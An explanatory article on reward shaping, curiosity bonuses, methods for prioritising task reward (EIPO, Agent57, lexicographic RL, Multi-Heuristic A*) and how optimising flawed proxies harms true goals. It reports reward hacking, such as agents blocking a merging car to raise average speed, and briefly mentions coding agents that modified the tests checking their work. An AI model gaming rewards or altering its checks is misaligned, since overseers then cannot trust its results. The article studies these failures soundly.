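An agent that learns where the key is can use that knowledge in the next game, so taking back the whole bonus at the end of each game has a drawback. Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) make this objection to Forbes and colleagues' correction in *BAMDP Shaping*. They instead define the potential over everything the agent has observed since training began, along with its current state. A BAMDP, or Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, describes learning by treating a gain in information as a move from one state to another.

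They split the value of such a state into two parts. The value of opportunity is what the current position would be worth if the agent had learned nothing, and the value of information is what the agent's knowledge adds. Watching static on a television brings new observations but no value of information. Searching an empty part of a maze has value of information because it leaves the agent less to search.

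Lidayan and colleagues proved that a bonus based on this wider kind of potential never changes which way of learning is best. They tested this by training an agent to learn quickly in a game with two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The agent had ten pulls and didn't know which lever was which. A useful hint is to keep pulling the first lever that pays, so the researchers counted those pulls. When they used the count as a potential, training found the best strategy sooner. When they gave the agent the count directly as a reward, it learned to stay with the first lever that paid, even if that was the 10% lever.

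A designer usually wants the agent to end up playing well, not just to learn in the best way. To guarantee this, Lidayan and colleagues add two conditions: the potential must never fall during training, and it must have an upper limit. The number of different rooms the agent has ever visited meets both. Such a potential must eventually almost stop rising, and from then on the bonus can give any policy at most a tiny advantage. Unlike Ng and colleagues' guarantee, this one applies only late in training.

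They tested this in Mountain Car, where a weak car in a valley has to rock back and forth to build up enough speed to reach a flag on a hill. It loses 1 point per step until it gets there. The researchers compared three bonuses based on the car's distance from the bottom of the valley:

- When they paid the distance as a reward, the car got further up the slopes early on but later avoided the flag, because reaching it would have ended the rewards.
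- When the distance was an ordinary potential, the agent didn't exploit the bonus, but it learned no faster than without one. The car has to roll back down to gain speed, and each time it did so it lost what it had earned.
- When the potential was a smoothed record of the greatest distance so far, the car lost nothing by rolling back, and it learned to reach the flag sooner.

Lidayan and colleagues also propose a fix for the noisy television problem. The agent would earn a bonus only when its predictions on a fixed set of examples became better than ever before. Watching static can't improve those predictions indefinitely.

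Forbes and colleagues' methods require the agent's expected total bonus to be the same whichever action it takes. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) drops this requirement, so a bonus can favor some actions as long as the best action stays the best. The paper reports better results in games with extremely rare rewards, where the earlier methods failed. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the new method as correcting the bonus during training, whereas the earlier ones restrict its form in advance.

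### Why a safe bonus may not help

Even a perfect potential can fail to help within a realistic amount of training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gave an agent the exact value of every square in a 25 × 25 grid as its potential. The agent learned the route quickly when its Q-values started at 0, but hadn't learned it after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

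With this potential, the best actions earn 0 and all others earn less. If the agent's initial estimate for every action is −1, a poor action that earns −0.1 looks better than any it hasn't tried, so the agent keeps repeating it. If the initial estimate is 1, every action earns less than estimated, so the agent has to try all of them, often several times.

Müller and Kudenko suggest adding a constant to the potential to match the agent's initial expectations. However, the potential must stay at zero where the game ends, so the constant adds a large bonus or penalty on the last step. In one of their grids, each step carried a penalty of 1 and γ was 0.95. To offset the penalty, they had to lower the potential everywhere except at the end of the game by about 20, so ending a game in any way added about 20 to the reward. In some runs the agent learned the route very quickly, while in others it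 got stuck going back to places where the time limit had ended an earlier game.

The bonus for a single step can also reward moving away from the goal. Suppose the bicycle is 1,000 meters from the goal, its potential is minus the distance, and γ is 0.99. Riding 5 meters toward the goal earns a bonus of 14.95, but riding 5 meters away still earns 5.05. An agent that has tried both will prefer to ride toward the goal, but one that has tried only riding away may conclude that riding away is good.

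A poor potential can make learning slower than it would be with no bonus. Wiewiora's result implies that a high potential on a dead end is equivalent to a false belief that the dead end is valuable, and the agent has to visit it repeatedly to correct that belief. If the potentials make the agent too pessimistic, the time it needs to find the goal can grow exponentially with the size of the game. The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change the best policy, but the agent may run out of training time before finding it.

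Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking of policies under the task reward, whatever that reward is. In CoastRunners, a potential that rose along the course would have helped the agent discover the finish line, but circling the lagoon would still have ranked above finishing. To make finishing the best policy, OpenAI would have had to change the task reward or add a bonus that altered the ranking.

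## How can several heuristics be balanced against the goal?

Potential-based shaping keeps a bonus from changing the best policy by making the agent later lose the bonus it gained. Mannion, Devlin and Mason (2017) proved in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that in tasks with several rewards of their own, it also leaves the best available trade-offs between those rewards unchanged. But agents never lose most novelty rewards, or many other bonuses, in this way. A designer who uses such bonuses needs another rule for what the agent should do when a bonus and the goal favor different actions.

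### One weight for the whole game

The usual rule is to add the rewards together:

total reward = task reward + λ × intrinsic reward

The weight λ determines how much novelty the agent requires in exchange for a point. If λ is 0.1, the agent will give up one point for anything that brings more than 10 units of novelty.

A small enough λ can be harmless. Suppose the best way to play a game earns at least 1 point more than any other way, and the novelty rewards in a game add up to between 0 and 50. If λ is below 1/50, novelty can never make up for the lost point. But nobody knows these numbers before training, and a λ that small may not get the agent to explore.

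The right λ also differs widely between games. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) calculated the λ at which novelty rewards from random network distillation would match the task rewards in size. It was about 5 in Venture, 23 in James Bond and 388 in Enduro. They then tried five values of λ in each of six games, and no value worked well in all six. Making the two rewards about equal helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge. The results were also hard to predict. In James Bond, a large λ did better than a very small one, even though points are easy to find there and an agent should need little curiosity.

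The best weight may depend on the learning algorithm too. In *World Model Agents with Change-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2025), two algorithms both did best with a weight of 0.0025 in a set of grid worlds. In the survival game Crafter, one did best with 0.005 and the other with 0.001. The researchers ran each setting only once, so chance may explain some of the difference.

Even within one game, an agent may need more curiosity before it has found any points than after. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right balance can also vary from state to state, and presents a method that adjusts the weight automatically. A fixed λ gives curiosity the same weight next to the exit as in an empty corridor.

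### Fading the bonus and separating the estimates

A simple way to favor the goal later in training is to reduce λ on a schedule. The agent then follows novelty early on and the task reward at the end. But the schedule depends only on how long training has lasted. If λ falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 1,000 training rounds, it will be 0.5 in round 500 whether or not the agent has found anything. An agent that still hasn't found the goal by round 1,000 has no bonus to guide it.

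Another approach is to learn a separate value estimate for each reward. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, used one network to estimate future task reward and another to estimate future novelty reward, then took a weighted sum of the two. They showed that, with a simple learning rule, this method optimizes the same objective as a single estimate of the combined reward, so it doesn't change which reward takes priority when the two conflict. However, learning is more stable because each network can adapt to the size and noisiness of its own reward.

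*Adventurer* (2025) also keeps the estimates separate, and rescales the novelty reward to keep it comparable in size to the task reward throughout training. Rescaling can matter a great deal. In James Bond, Chen and colleagues' agent with a fixed novelty weight averaged 3,972 points, while one trained on the task reward alone averaged 13,416. When they rescaled the task rewards by how much those rewards varied, the agent with the novelty reward averaged 13,474. Much of the apparent distraction by curiosity may have come from adding two rewards on very different scales.

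### Requiring the agent to earn as much as it could without curiosity

Chen and colleagues' method, Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), trains the agent to maximize the sum of task and novelty rewards, but only among policies that earn as much task reward as the best policy trained on task reward alone. The agent can then use novelty to choose between two equally good routes to the goal, but it can't give up the goal to gain more novelty reward.

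Nobody knows in advance how much the best task-only policy would earn, so EIPO trains such a policy alongside the curious one and uses it as the standard. The curious policy, which the paper calls the mixed policy, learns from this reward:

(1 + α) × task reward + intrinsic reward

The multiplier α starts at 0.5 and changes during training, and the task reward is multiplied by 1 + α. Suppose one action brings a task reward of 1 and another brings a novelty reward of 3. The task reward counts as 1.5 when α is 0.5, which is less than the novelty reward, but it counts as 5 when α is 4, which is more.

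Training alternates between the two policies:

1. The mixed policy plays, and the task-only policy learns from those games. It can therefore learn to collect points that it would never have found by itself.
2. When this stops bringing improvement, the task-only policy plays, and the mixed policy learns from its games.
3. When this stops bringing improvement too, the algorithm estimates which policy earns more task reward. If the mixed policy earns less, α rises. If it earns more, α falls. Then the mixed policy plays again.

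One policy can learn from the other's games only if the two behave similarly, so the algorithm limits how much a single update can gain by making them differ.

If neither policy has found any points, both earn 0 and α does not rise, so the mixed policy can keep exploring. Once the task-only policy earns points that the mixed policy misses, α rises. However, the constraint only requires the mixed policy to match the task-only policy's score. If the task-only policy has learned to fetch a nearby coin but has not found a distant chest, the mixed policy can satisfy the constraint by earning as many points as the coin is worth.

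Chen and colleagues first tested EIPO in a small grid world. The agent earned 1 point for each step it spent at a spot at the top of the map. In each game, dots appeared in new random places along a corridor at the bottom. EIPO did best, while an agent with a fixed novelty weight was distracted by the dots and did worse than an agent without curiosity. EIPO's α fell for roughly the first half million steps, levelled off as the agent found the goal, and rose after about a million steps.

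### What EIPO achieved on 61 Atari games

The main test used 61 Atari games, with at least five training runs per method in each game. The researchers measured how likely a run of one method was to outscore a run of another in the same game, counting a tie as half a win. A result of 0.5 means neither method has an advantage.

An agent trained with a fixed-weight novelty reward had a 0.49 probability of outscoring one trained on the task reward alone, so the novelty reward helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO's probability of outscoring the task-reward agent was 0.65, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.67. Its probability of outscoring an agent whose novelty weight faded over time was 0.59. These advantages are consistent but not overwhelming, since an agent without curiosity would still outscore EIPO in about a third of comparisons.

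The average scores show how much the results varied between games. The last three columns all use rescaled task rewards.

| Game | Task reward only | Fixed novelty weight | Fixed weight, rescaled | Fading weight, rescaled | EIPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 2,485 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 50,798 |
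| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,146 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 4,929 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 20,078 | 12,472 |

EIPO kept the benefit of curiosity in Montezuma's Revenge, but so did a fixed weight. In James Bond, EIPO avoided the harm from curiosity, though rescaling had already removed most of it. Star Gunner is stronger evidence for EIPO, because EIPO scored three times as much there as the rescaled agent with a fixed weight. Chen and colleagues write that EIPO matched or beat the task-only agent in every game, but EIPO's average score was lower in several, including Gopher and Asterix.

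They looked separately at the 30 games in which the fixed novelty reward had beaten the task reward alone. After subtracting the score of random play, EIPO scored on average 436 times as much as the task-only agent on these games, and the rescaled fixed weight scored 427 times as much. Those averages are not very informative, because they come almost entirely from Montezuma's Revenge, where the task-only agent averaged 0.2 points. The medians were 1.13 for EIPO, 1.05 for the rescaled fixed weight and 1.22 for the original fixed weight, so EIPO had no clear advantage on games that reward exploration.

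The evidence that the balance should change during training is stronger. In most games α rose over time, as it would under a fading schedule. But it fell in some games, including Carnival, where the score jumped near the end of training as the agent became more curious.

EIPO worked less consistently with a different novelty reward, based on errors in predicting the next screen. In the game Kaboom!, the screen flashes bright colors when the player dies, so the agent received a high novelty reward for dying. EIPO reduced the damage but could not always remove it. In Enduro, it still performed poorly because it couldn't turn the novelty reward off completely.

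### Learning a bonus that raises the task reward

A designer can also adjust the bonus itself. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, trained a network to produce an intrinsic reward for each action. The policy changes slightly to earn more of the combined intrinsic and task reward. The method then calculates how a small change in the intrinsic reward would have altered that update, and whether the altered policy would have earned more task reward. It adjusts the intrinsic reward in the direction that increases task reward. If the bonus for an action leads the agent to earn fewer points, the bonus should therefore shrink.

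The method improved scores in all 15 Atari games that the researchers tried, by more than 10% in nine of them. They had picked games in which the original agent played well but still had room to improve. The comparison favored the new method because they searched for the best λ in each game and reported the best results, but left the original agent at its standard settings. On five simulated robots that received their task reward only every 20 steps, the learned reward helped in four and hurt in one. In three of the five, agents trained only on the learned reward did about as well as agents trained on both rewards.

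This method depends on the agent earning some task reward. In a game like Montezuma's Revenge, where early attempts all score 0, the calculation has no successes to use. The method also measures a bonus by its effect on the next update, so it may miss a bonus that helps only after long exploration.

A bonus that raises the task reward during training can also fail when the environment changes. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) searched for useful bonuses in small grid worlds. Each bonus worked like a set of appetites, rewarding the agent for seeing new views, picking things up, dropping them, and opening or closing doors and boxes. Two search methods tried 240 versions on two tasks and kept the ones that agents succeeded with most often.

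One selected bonus also helped on a third task that the search had not used. Agents with this bonus learned more than agents with only the task reward or a simple novelty bonus, but they solved the task in just 4 of 20 runs. Agents with a bonus designed by hand for that task's key and locked door solved it in all 20.

Metoyer then gave agents an extra action that satisfied every appetite at once. On one of the original tasks, the average success rate over training fell from 83% to 14%, below that of agents with no bonus. The bonuses in a game could not total more than about 0.64, so the agents could not earn unlimited reward by repeating the action. Selecting a bonus for its results had not protected against a shortcut that was absent during the selection.

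### Letting the score choose how curious to be

Agent57, named after the 57 Atari games in a standard benchmark, uses a range of weights on novelty instead of looking for a single correct one. Badia and colleagues trained 32 policies together, from one that ignored novelty to very curious ones. The less curious policies also had higher discount factors, which gave more weight to distant rewards.

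Before each game, a selection rule picks one policy to play. It favors the policies that have earned the most task reward in recent games, ignoring older games because the policies keep changing. During training, it picks at random half the time to keep testing the others. Early in training, a curious policy may be the only one that finds points. Later, a less curious policy can collect the same points faster and take over.

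Never Give Up, an earlier agent by the same group, also trained policies with different amounts of curiosity but played them all equally often. It did well on hard games but played Surround about as badly as a random agent, while a related agent without curiosity got the best possible score. Agent57 was the first learning agent to beat the human benchmark on all 57 games, though that benchmark may understate what people can achieve. Agent57's rule for selecting policies was only one of its improvements, since the researchers also separated the value estimates and trained on longer stretches of play.

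*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) separates the roles further. Several exploratory policies each follow their own intrinsic reward, and the method uses the task reward they find to update a base policy that aims only for task reward. An intrinsic reward can still lead an exploratory policy somewhere useless, but it never counts as reward for the base policy.

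### Making a win count for more than any bonus

A large enough bonus can always outweigh the goal in a weighted sum. A designer can prevent this by giving the goal priority. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) did this in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*. Their agent, EMPA, learns the rules of a simple video game, simulates the results of different actions, and searches for a plan that wins.

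EMPA scores imagined states on three levels. A win is worth infinity and a loss minus infinity. Below that, the agent gets credit for subgoals, such as picking up one of several diamonds when it needs them all. It also gets a little credit for each step toward the next diamond. With n diamonds left and the nearest one d squares away, the two lower levels add up to:

100/n − d/n²

With four diamonds left, a step toward the nearest one adds 1/16, or about 0.06. Picking up that diamond raises the first term from 25 to 33.3. The second term drops if the next diamond is far away, but that diamond would have to be about 75 squares away to cancel the gain. On a small board, steps therefore do little more than break ties between states with the same number of diamonds left. Still, collecting diamonds only has a large weight, not the strict priority that winning has.

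The agent also can't collect these credits repeatedly, because EMPA uses them to compare imagined states, as a chess program uses its evaluation function. It doesn't receive a reward each time it steps toward a diamond.

EMPA gives curiosity a high priority. When the agent hasn't yet seen what happens if two kinds of object touch, it makes finding out a goal alongside winning. EMPA sometimes keeps looking for new ways to win after it has found one, which makes it slower than people who repeat what worked. But most questions about what happens when objects touch only need to be answered once, so this curiosity runs out, unlike an agent's interest in static.

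On 79 of 90 games, EMPA learned between a tenth as efficiently and ten times as efficiently as people. A standard deep-learning agent was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90. This difference reflects EMPA's built-in knowledge more than its priorities, since EMPA was given a list of objects and their positions and the kinds of rules a game could have. Tsividis and colleagues tested the lower priorities more directly by removing the credit for subgoals or for steps. The agent then failed to win even one level of some games, because an infinite reward for winning doesn't help a planner that can't search far enough ahead to find a win.

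### Strict priority in a learning agent

Lexicographic reinforcement learning trains agents to pursue several objectives in strict order of priority. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only if the first letters match. Tom Murphy's program compared lists of bytes this way, but its choice of which bytes to put first was a guess.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that keeps a separate value estimate for each reward. In every state, it finds the actions whose estimate for the first reward is within a small tolerance τ of the best. Among those, it picks the action with the highest estimate for the second reward. Suppose an agent has these choices:

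| Action | Chance of winning | Future novelty reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go through the exit | 0.900 | 0 |
| Check a side room first | 0.895 | 5 |
| Watch a waterfall | 0.500 | 100 |

With a weighted sum and λ = 0.01, the totals are 0.900, 0.945 and 1.5, so the agent watches the waterfall. With strict priority and τ = 0.01, the agent rules out the waterfall and checks the side room. It would do the same even if the waterfall offered a million units of novelty.

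The tolerance is necessary because learned estimates are never exact. If τ were 0, tiny errors would decide nearly every choice and the second reward would almost never matter. Leela had a similar problem when it chose between a 99.8% and a 99.9% chance of winning. But a tolerance lets the agent give up a little of the goal at every step. Skalse and colleagues proved that the total loss on the first reward is eventually at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 1, which is the whole value of a win. To guarantee the best policy, τ must be smaller than the smallest true difference between any two actions, which is normally unknown. The agent must also keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible in a large game.

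EIPO's constraint, taken literally, sets the same priority, because it uses novelty only to choose among policies with the highest task reward. Skalse and colleagues also have a version for neural networks that uses multipliers much like α. Both methods approach strict priority gradually, so an agent may violate it during training.

A related approach treats a reward as satisfied once it passes a threshold, then moves on to the next. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) point out that earlier methods of this kind had no theoretical guarantees and could fail to reach the goal. They propose fixes that help in many cases.

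### Letting unreliable heuristics propose and a reliable one check

A program that searches for a route can use several inaccurate estimates of the remaining distance and still guarantee a reasonably short route. Many such programs use A\*. For each state s, A\* adds the length of the route so far, g(s), to a heuristic h(s), which estimates the remaining length. It then explores the state with the lowest total. If h never overestimates the remaining length, it is admissible, and A\* finds the shortest route. Multiplying an admissible h by a weight w above 1 makes the search greedier and often faster, and the route it finds is at most w times as long as the shortest one.

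A search that uses a single admissible heuristic can get stuck. Straight-line distance, for example, leads it into every dead end that points toward the exit. A designer can often think of other useful hints, such as the distance to a key, but these may overestimate the cost. In *Multi-Heuristic A\**, Aine, Swaminathan and colleagues (2014) combine any number of such hints with one heuristic, h₀, that must be consistent, meaning it is admissible and never falls by more than the cost of a move. They call the search that uses h₀ the anchor.

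Each heuristic hᵢ keeps its own list of states to explore, ranked by this key:

key = g(s) + w₁ × hᵢ(s)

The search cycles through the unreliable heuristics. It explores a heuristic's best state only if that state's key is at most w₂ times the lowest key in the anchor's list. Otherwise, it explores a state from the anchor's list. The final route is at most w₁ × w₂ times as long as the shortest one.

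Suppose w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 2, so the route can cost at most four times the minimum. The anchor's best state took 3 moves to reach, and h₀ estimates 4 more, so its key is 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. Other heuristics may therefore explore states with keys up to 22:

- The key-finding heuristic proposes a state that took 4 moves to reach and estimates 8 more. Its key is 4 + 2 × 8 = 20, so it may explore the state.
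- A monster-avoiding heuristic proposes a state that also took 4 moves, but estimates 30 more. Its key is 64, so the anchor takes that turn.

Suppose the key-finding heuristic then finds an 18-move route to the exit while the anchor's lowest key is still 11. If no other state on that heuristic's list has a key lower than 18, the search returns this route. The anchor's lowest key can never exceed w₁ times the length of the shortest route, so the shortest route must take at least 11/2 = 5.5 moves. The 18-move route is therefore at most about 3.3 times as long as the shortest one, within the guaranteed factor of four. This bound can be calculated without knowing the shortest route or whether the key-finding heuristic was any good.

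Aine and colleagues tested the method on a robot that had to move around a kitchen and reach for things. It solved 81% of the problems within 60 seconds, compared with 31% for weighted A\* with a single heuristic. A greedy search that used several heuristics without a cost bound solved 76%, but its routes cost 57% more. The researchers had set the bound at 50 times the minimum cost, so it guaranteed little about the quality of the routes.

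The method has its own version of the λ problem, because it adds g and h even if they have different units. Narayanan, Aine and Likhachev (2015) address this in *Improved Multi-Heuristic A\* for Searching with Uncalibrated Heuristics*. They describe a robot that gets stuck at a doorway with its arms spread. A good hint is to prefer positions with the arms tucked in, but that doesn't measure the distance left to travel. If the hint's values are too large, they never pass the anchor's test and the program ignores the hint. In their solution, the anchor first selects the states that could still lead to a good enough route, and each hint only ranks those states. The hint's scale then no longer matters, and the bound on how far the route can be from optimal still holds.

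*A-MHA\** (Natarajan, Saleem and colleagues, 2025) describes a version, first developed in 2019, that finds a rough route quickly and then tightens the bound while time remains. On sliding puzzles with 63 tiles, it solved 88% of cases, compared with 71% for a similar method with one heuristic. On average, it lowered its bound from 25 times the optimum to 4 times. The extra heuristics helped it find a first solution sooner but slowed its progress toward the best one.

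### What the protection costs

All these methods need a goal that the program can measure. Multi-Heuristic A\* needs a way to recognize the goal, the cost of each move, and one reliable heuristic. EIPO, Agent57 and Zheng and colleagues' method treat the task reward as the goal. In CoastRunners, where the task reward was the game's score, EIPO would have pushed the curious policy to earn as many points as a policy that circled the lagoon. Agent57 would have favored whichever policy circled best. Giving the score strict priority would have ruled out finishing the race, no matter how large a bonus the designer offered for it.

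Strict priority also gives no guidance until the agent has some experience of the goal. If an agent has never won, its estimated chance of winning is about the same for every action, so it chooses entirely by the second reward. That could be useful if the second reward leads toward the goal, but if it leads the agent around a circuit, the agent may never get the first win it needs for the higher priority to take effect.

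Capping a bonus has a similar drawback. *ICPO* (2025), a method for training language models, rewards answers for correctness and format and adds a bonus based on the model's own preferences among its answers. It limits the bonus to a fixed fraction of the correctness and format reward so that the bonus doesn't dominate. As a result, an answer that earns nothing for correctness or format can't get a positive bonus, even if it is promising.

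EMPA gets some feedback before it wins by breaking the goal into subgoals. It can do this because almost every game it was tested on is won or lost when the number of some object reaches zero. Once it guesses which object that is, it can count how many are left. If winning can't be described this simply, the designer has to choose the intermediate steps by hand or learn them, and an error in those steps can mislead the agent until it wins.

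## What can be done when the real goal cannot be measured?

The constraint methods in the last section protect a goal that a program can measure. Outside games, the goal often cannot be measured. A city can record how fast its traffic moves, but it has no measure of how well its streets work for the people who use them. The designer still has to train the agent on some measure of progress, and has to assume that improving it also serves the goal, whereas a game designer could check who won.

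### Do stronger agents neglect the goal more?

Games give mixed evidence on whether more capable systems exploit flawed measures more. OpenAI's more skilled Minecraft agents did not use the fake crafting tables, but Motif's agents used hallucination to "find" the Oracle most often when they had the most capable judge. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the question in four simulated tasks. They wrote a true reward for each task but trained the agents on a total of nine flawed proxies. They then measured how the true reward changed as they made the agents' networks 100 to 10,000 times larger.

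| Task | Proxies for which the true reward fell | Proxies for which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Road traffic | Average speed instead of commute time; speed measured only near a merge; too small a penalty for changing lanes | Too small a penalty for acceleration |
| COVID restrictions | Political cost left out | Health cost weighted too low |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk instead of the cost of treatment | |
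| Riverraid, an Atari flying game | | Smooth flying weighted too low; staying alive with little shooting |

For four of the five harmful proxies, the true reward fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size. In the merging task, smaller networks let a car join the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are driving at 30 meters per second and would slow to 28 to let one more in. The average speed of all 21 cars is 28 if the car merges and 20 × 30/21, or about 28.6, if it never moves. Stopping the car therefore improves the proxy, average speed, even though the car's passengers never get to work.

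Most of the proxies, including most of the harmful ones, were strongly correlated with the true reward. The proxy reward also kept rising as the true reward fell, so a designer looking only at the training figures would not have noticed the problem.

In Riverraid, the "little shooting" proxy worked well because larger networks flew better and passed more checkpoints, which earn points, although some agents found a bug that let the plane hover safely at the start. The other Riverraid proxy was less safe than it appears in the table. Larger networks did no harm, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward.

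Some of the failures are debatable. The larger COVID network imposed restrictions earlier, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Its result counts as worse only because people may resent restrictions imposed before they see anyone falling ill. The larger insulin network reduced the patient's risk but spent more on insulin than it saved in hospital visits, and many patients would accept that. The traffic results are the clearest evidence of harm.

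These experiments are nearly five years old and used small networks trained from scratch, so their thresholds don't carry over to current systems. A similar pattern has appeared in language models. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton trained language models on a learned reward and checked them against a "gold standard" one. The gold-standard reward rose and then fell, but fell less steeply when the learned reward came from a larger model or more data. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) cites recent reports of coding agents that modified the tests meant to check their work.

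Pan and colleagues also tried to catch harmful policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared each policy's actions with those of a smaller policy that people had checked. This assumes that harmful policies act differently from the trusted one and that good policies don't. Every detector did little better than guessing, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks. One told good policies from bad ones 88% of the time on the COVID task but only 57% of the time on one of the traffic tasks.

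### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out?

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) attribute the rise and fall to scarce resources. In their model, people want more of several attributes of the world, but the proxy includes only some of them. Beyond some point, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Because users have limited attention, the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below 0 and that the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

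| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

As long as any diversity is left, the agent can give some up and use the freed attention to raise revenue. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum.

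They also proved that the true value can fall below any given level if some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The proof requires a condition called compactness, which roughly means that changing the world too much in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first result but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies do harm. It is too weak, because the omitted attribute may have a minimum that isn't very bad. It is also too strong, because it excludes any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, and maximizing a proxy can do harm even with such a limit.

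In Neth's example, the true value is x + y, where x is happiness and y is beauty. Neither can be negative, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. A program that maximizes happiness alone ends at y = 0 and x of about 4.25, so the true value is also about 4.25. That is a fall from 6 if the program started at x = y = 3, but a rise from 4 if it started at x = y = 2, although compactness holds in both cases.

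Neth instead compares the result with the present. If some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's, then maximizing the proxy will eventually leave things worse than they are now. This condition holds for the first starting point and fails for the second, as it should. It seems to describe many real situations reasonably well, but a designer can't use it to predict how soon the harm will begin.

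A proxy can also contain an error even when it covers everything people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines how rare such errors must be. It describes a railway junction with two switches and four possible settings. People rate three of the settings 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and they rate the fourth, which makes two trains crash, 0. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1 will cause the crash if it optimizes hard enough.

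Cross and colleagues proved that if people consider no state perfect, an error about a single state can allow the worst outcome. With 20 switches, the designer would have to rule out a mistake about each of roughly a million settings. But the theorem shows only that a disastrous proxy could pass a less strict check, not how likely training is to produce one.

These results all assume that the agent optimizes the proxy as far as it can. Marklund and colleagues (2026) also consider weaker optimization. They prove that, under certain conditions, an extremely capable agent with a fixed proxy will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. One condition is that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. This is unrealistic, but they argue that a limited ability to generalize would not help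 much. They also prove that, even with very little information, there is some proxy and some limited amount of optimization that is better than having no agent. They call this Goldilocks' law. The proof doesn't show how to find the right amount of optimization.

### Changing the proxy along the way

One remedy that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose is to keep updating the proxy. In the website example, an attribute at level s yields 1/(2s) of value per unit of attention. At the start this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so revenue and engagement are the right two attributes for the proxy to count. Once all four reach 5, each yields 0.1, and people should stop the agent or change the proxy.

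To guarantee an improvement, the agent must also change things slowly enough for people to keep up and not waste resources. If the agent might destroy a great deal of well-being for a tiny gain in revenue, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off at once.

This remedy requires knowing which attributes currently matter most, instead of measuring the whole goal. Neth objects that a designer who could measure that would hardly need a proxy. Neth considers a more modest rule, under which people stop the agent whenever things seem to be getting worse and then look for a better proxy. They then need to know only whether the true value is rising or falling. They will stop too late if the harm appears late, and they may stop an agent that was helping if something else is causing the decline.

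### Stopping before the true reward falls

Karwowski and colleagues developed a stopping rule that doesn't depend on anyone noticing a decline. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later steps less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a shape with flat sides. The policy's return is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. A reward function therefore corresponds to a direction, and training moves the policy in that direction as far as the shape allows.

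Suppose an agent has ten minutes per game. It spends x minutes collecting points and y minutes looking for the exit, and it idles for the rest. The proxy reward is x, while the true reward is x + 2y. At first x = 2 and y = 4, so the true reward is 10. Training on the proxy replaces idle time with collecting until x = 6 and y = 4, which raises the true reward to 14. The policy is now on the boundary of the possible values of x and y because no idle time is left, so the agent can collect more points only by searching less. Further training moves the policy along that boundary to x = 10 and y = 0, and the true reward falls back to 10.

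Whether the true reward falls when the policy reaches a side depends on the angle between the directions of the two rewards, which is about 63° in this example. If the true reward were 2x + y, the angle would be about 27°, and the true reward would keep rising from 16 to 20 along the same side.

The rule requires the designer to supply an upper limit θ on this angle. Training stops when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin θ times the length of the proxy's direction vector (here 1). The agent gains 1 per unit before it reaches the side and about 0.71 per unit afterward. If θ is 65°, sin θ is about 0.91, so training stops at the side with a true reward of 14.

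The designer sets a limit on the angle, θ, instead of measuring the goal. If the designer wrongly sets θ to 30°, sin θ is 0.5, so training continues to the end and loses all its gains. If the designer sets θ to 65° but the true reward is 2x + y, training stops at 16 when it could have reached 20. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from occasional expert judgements or from the amount of data used to learn the reward.

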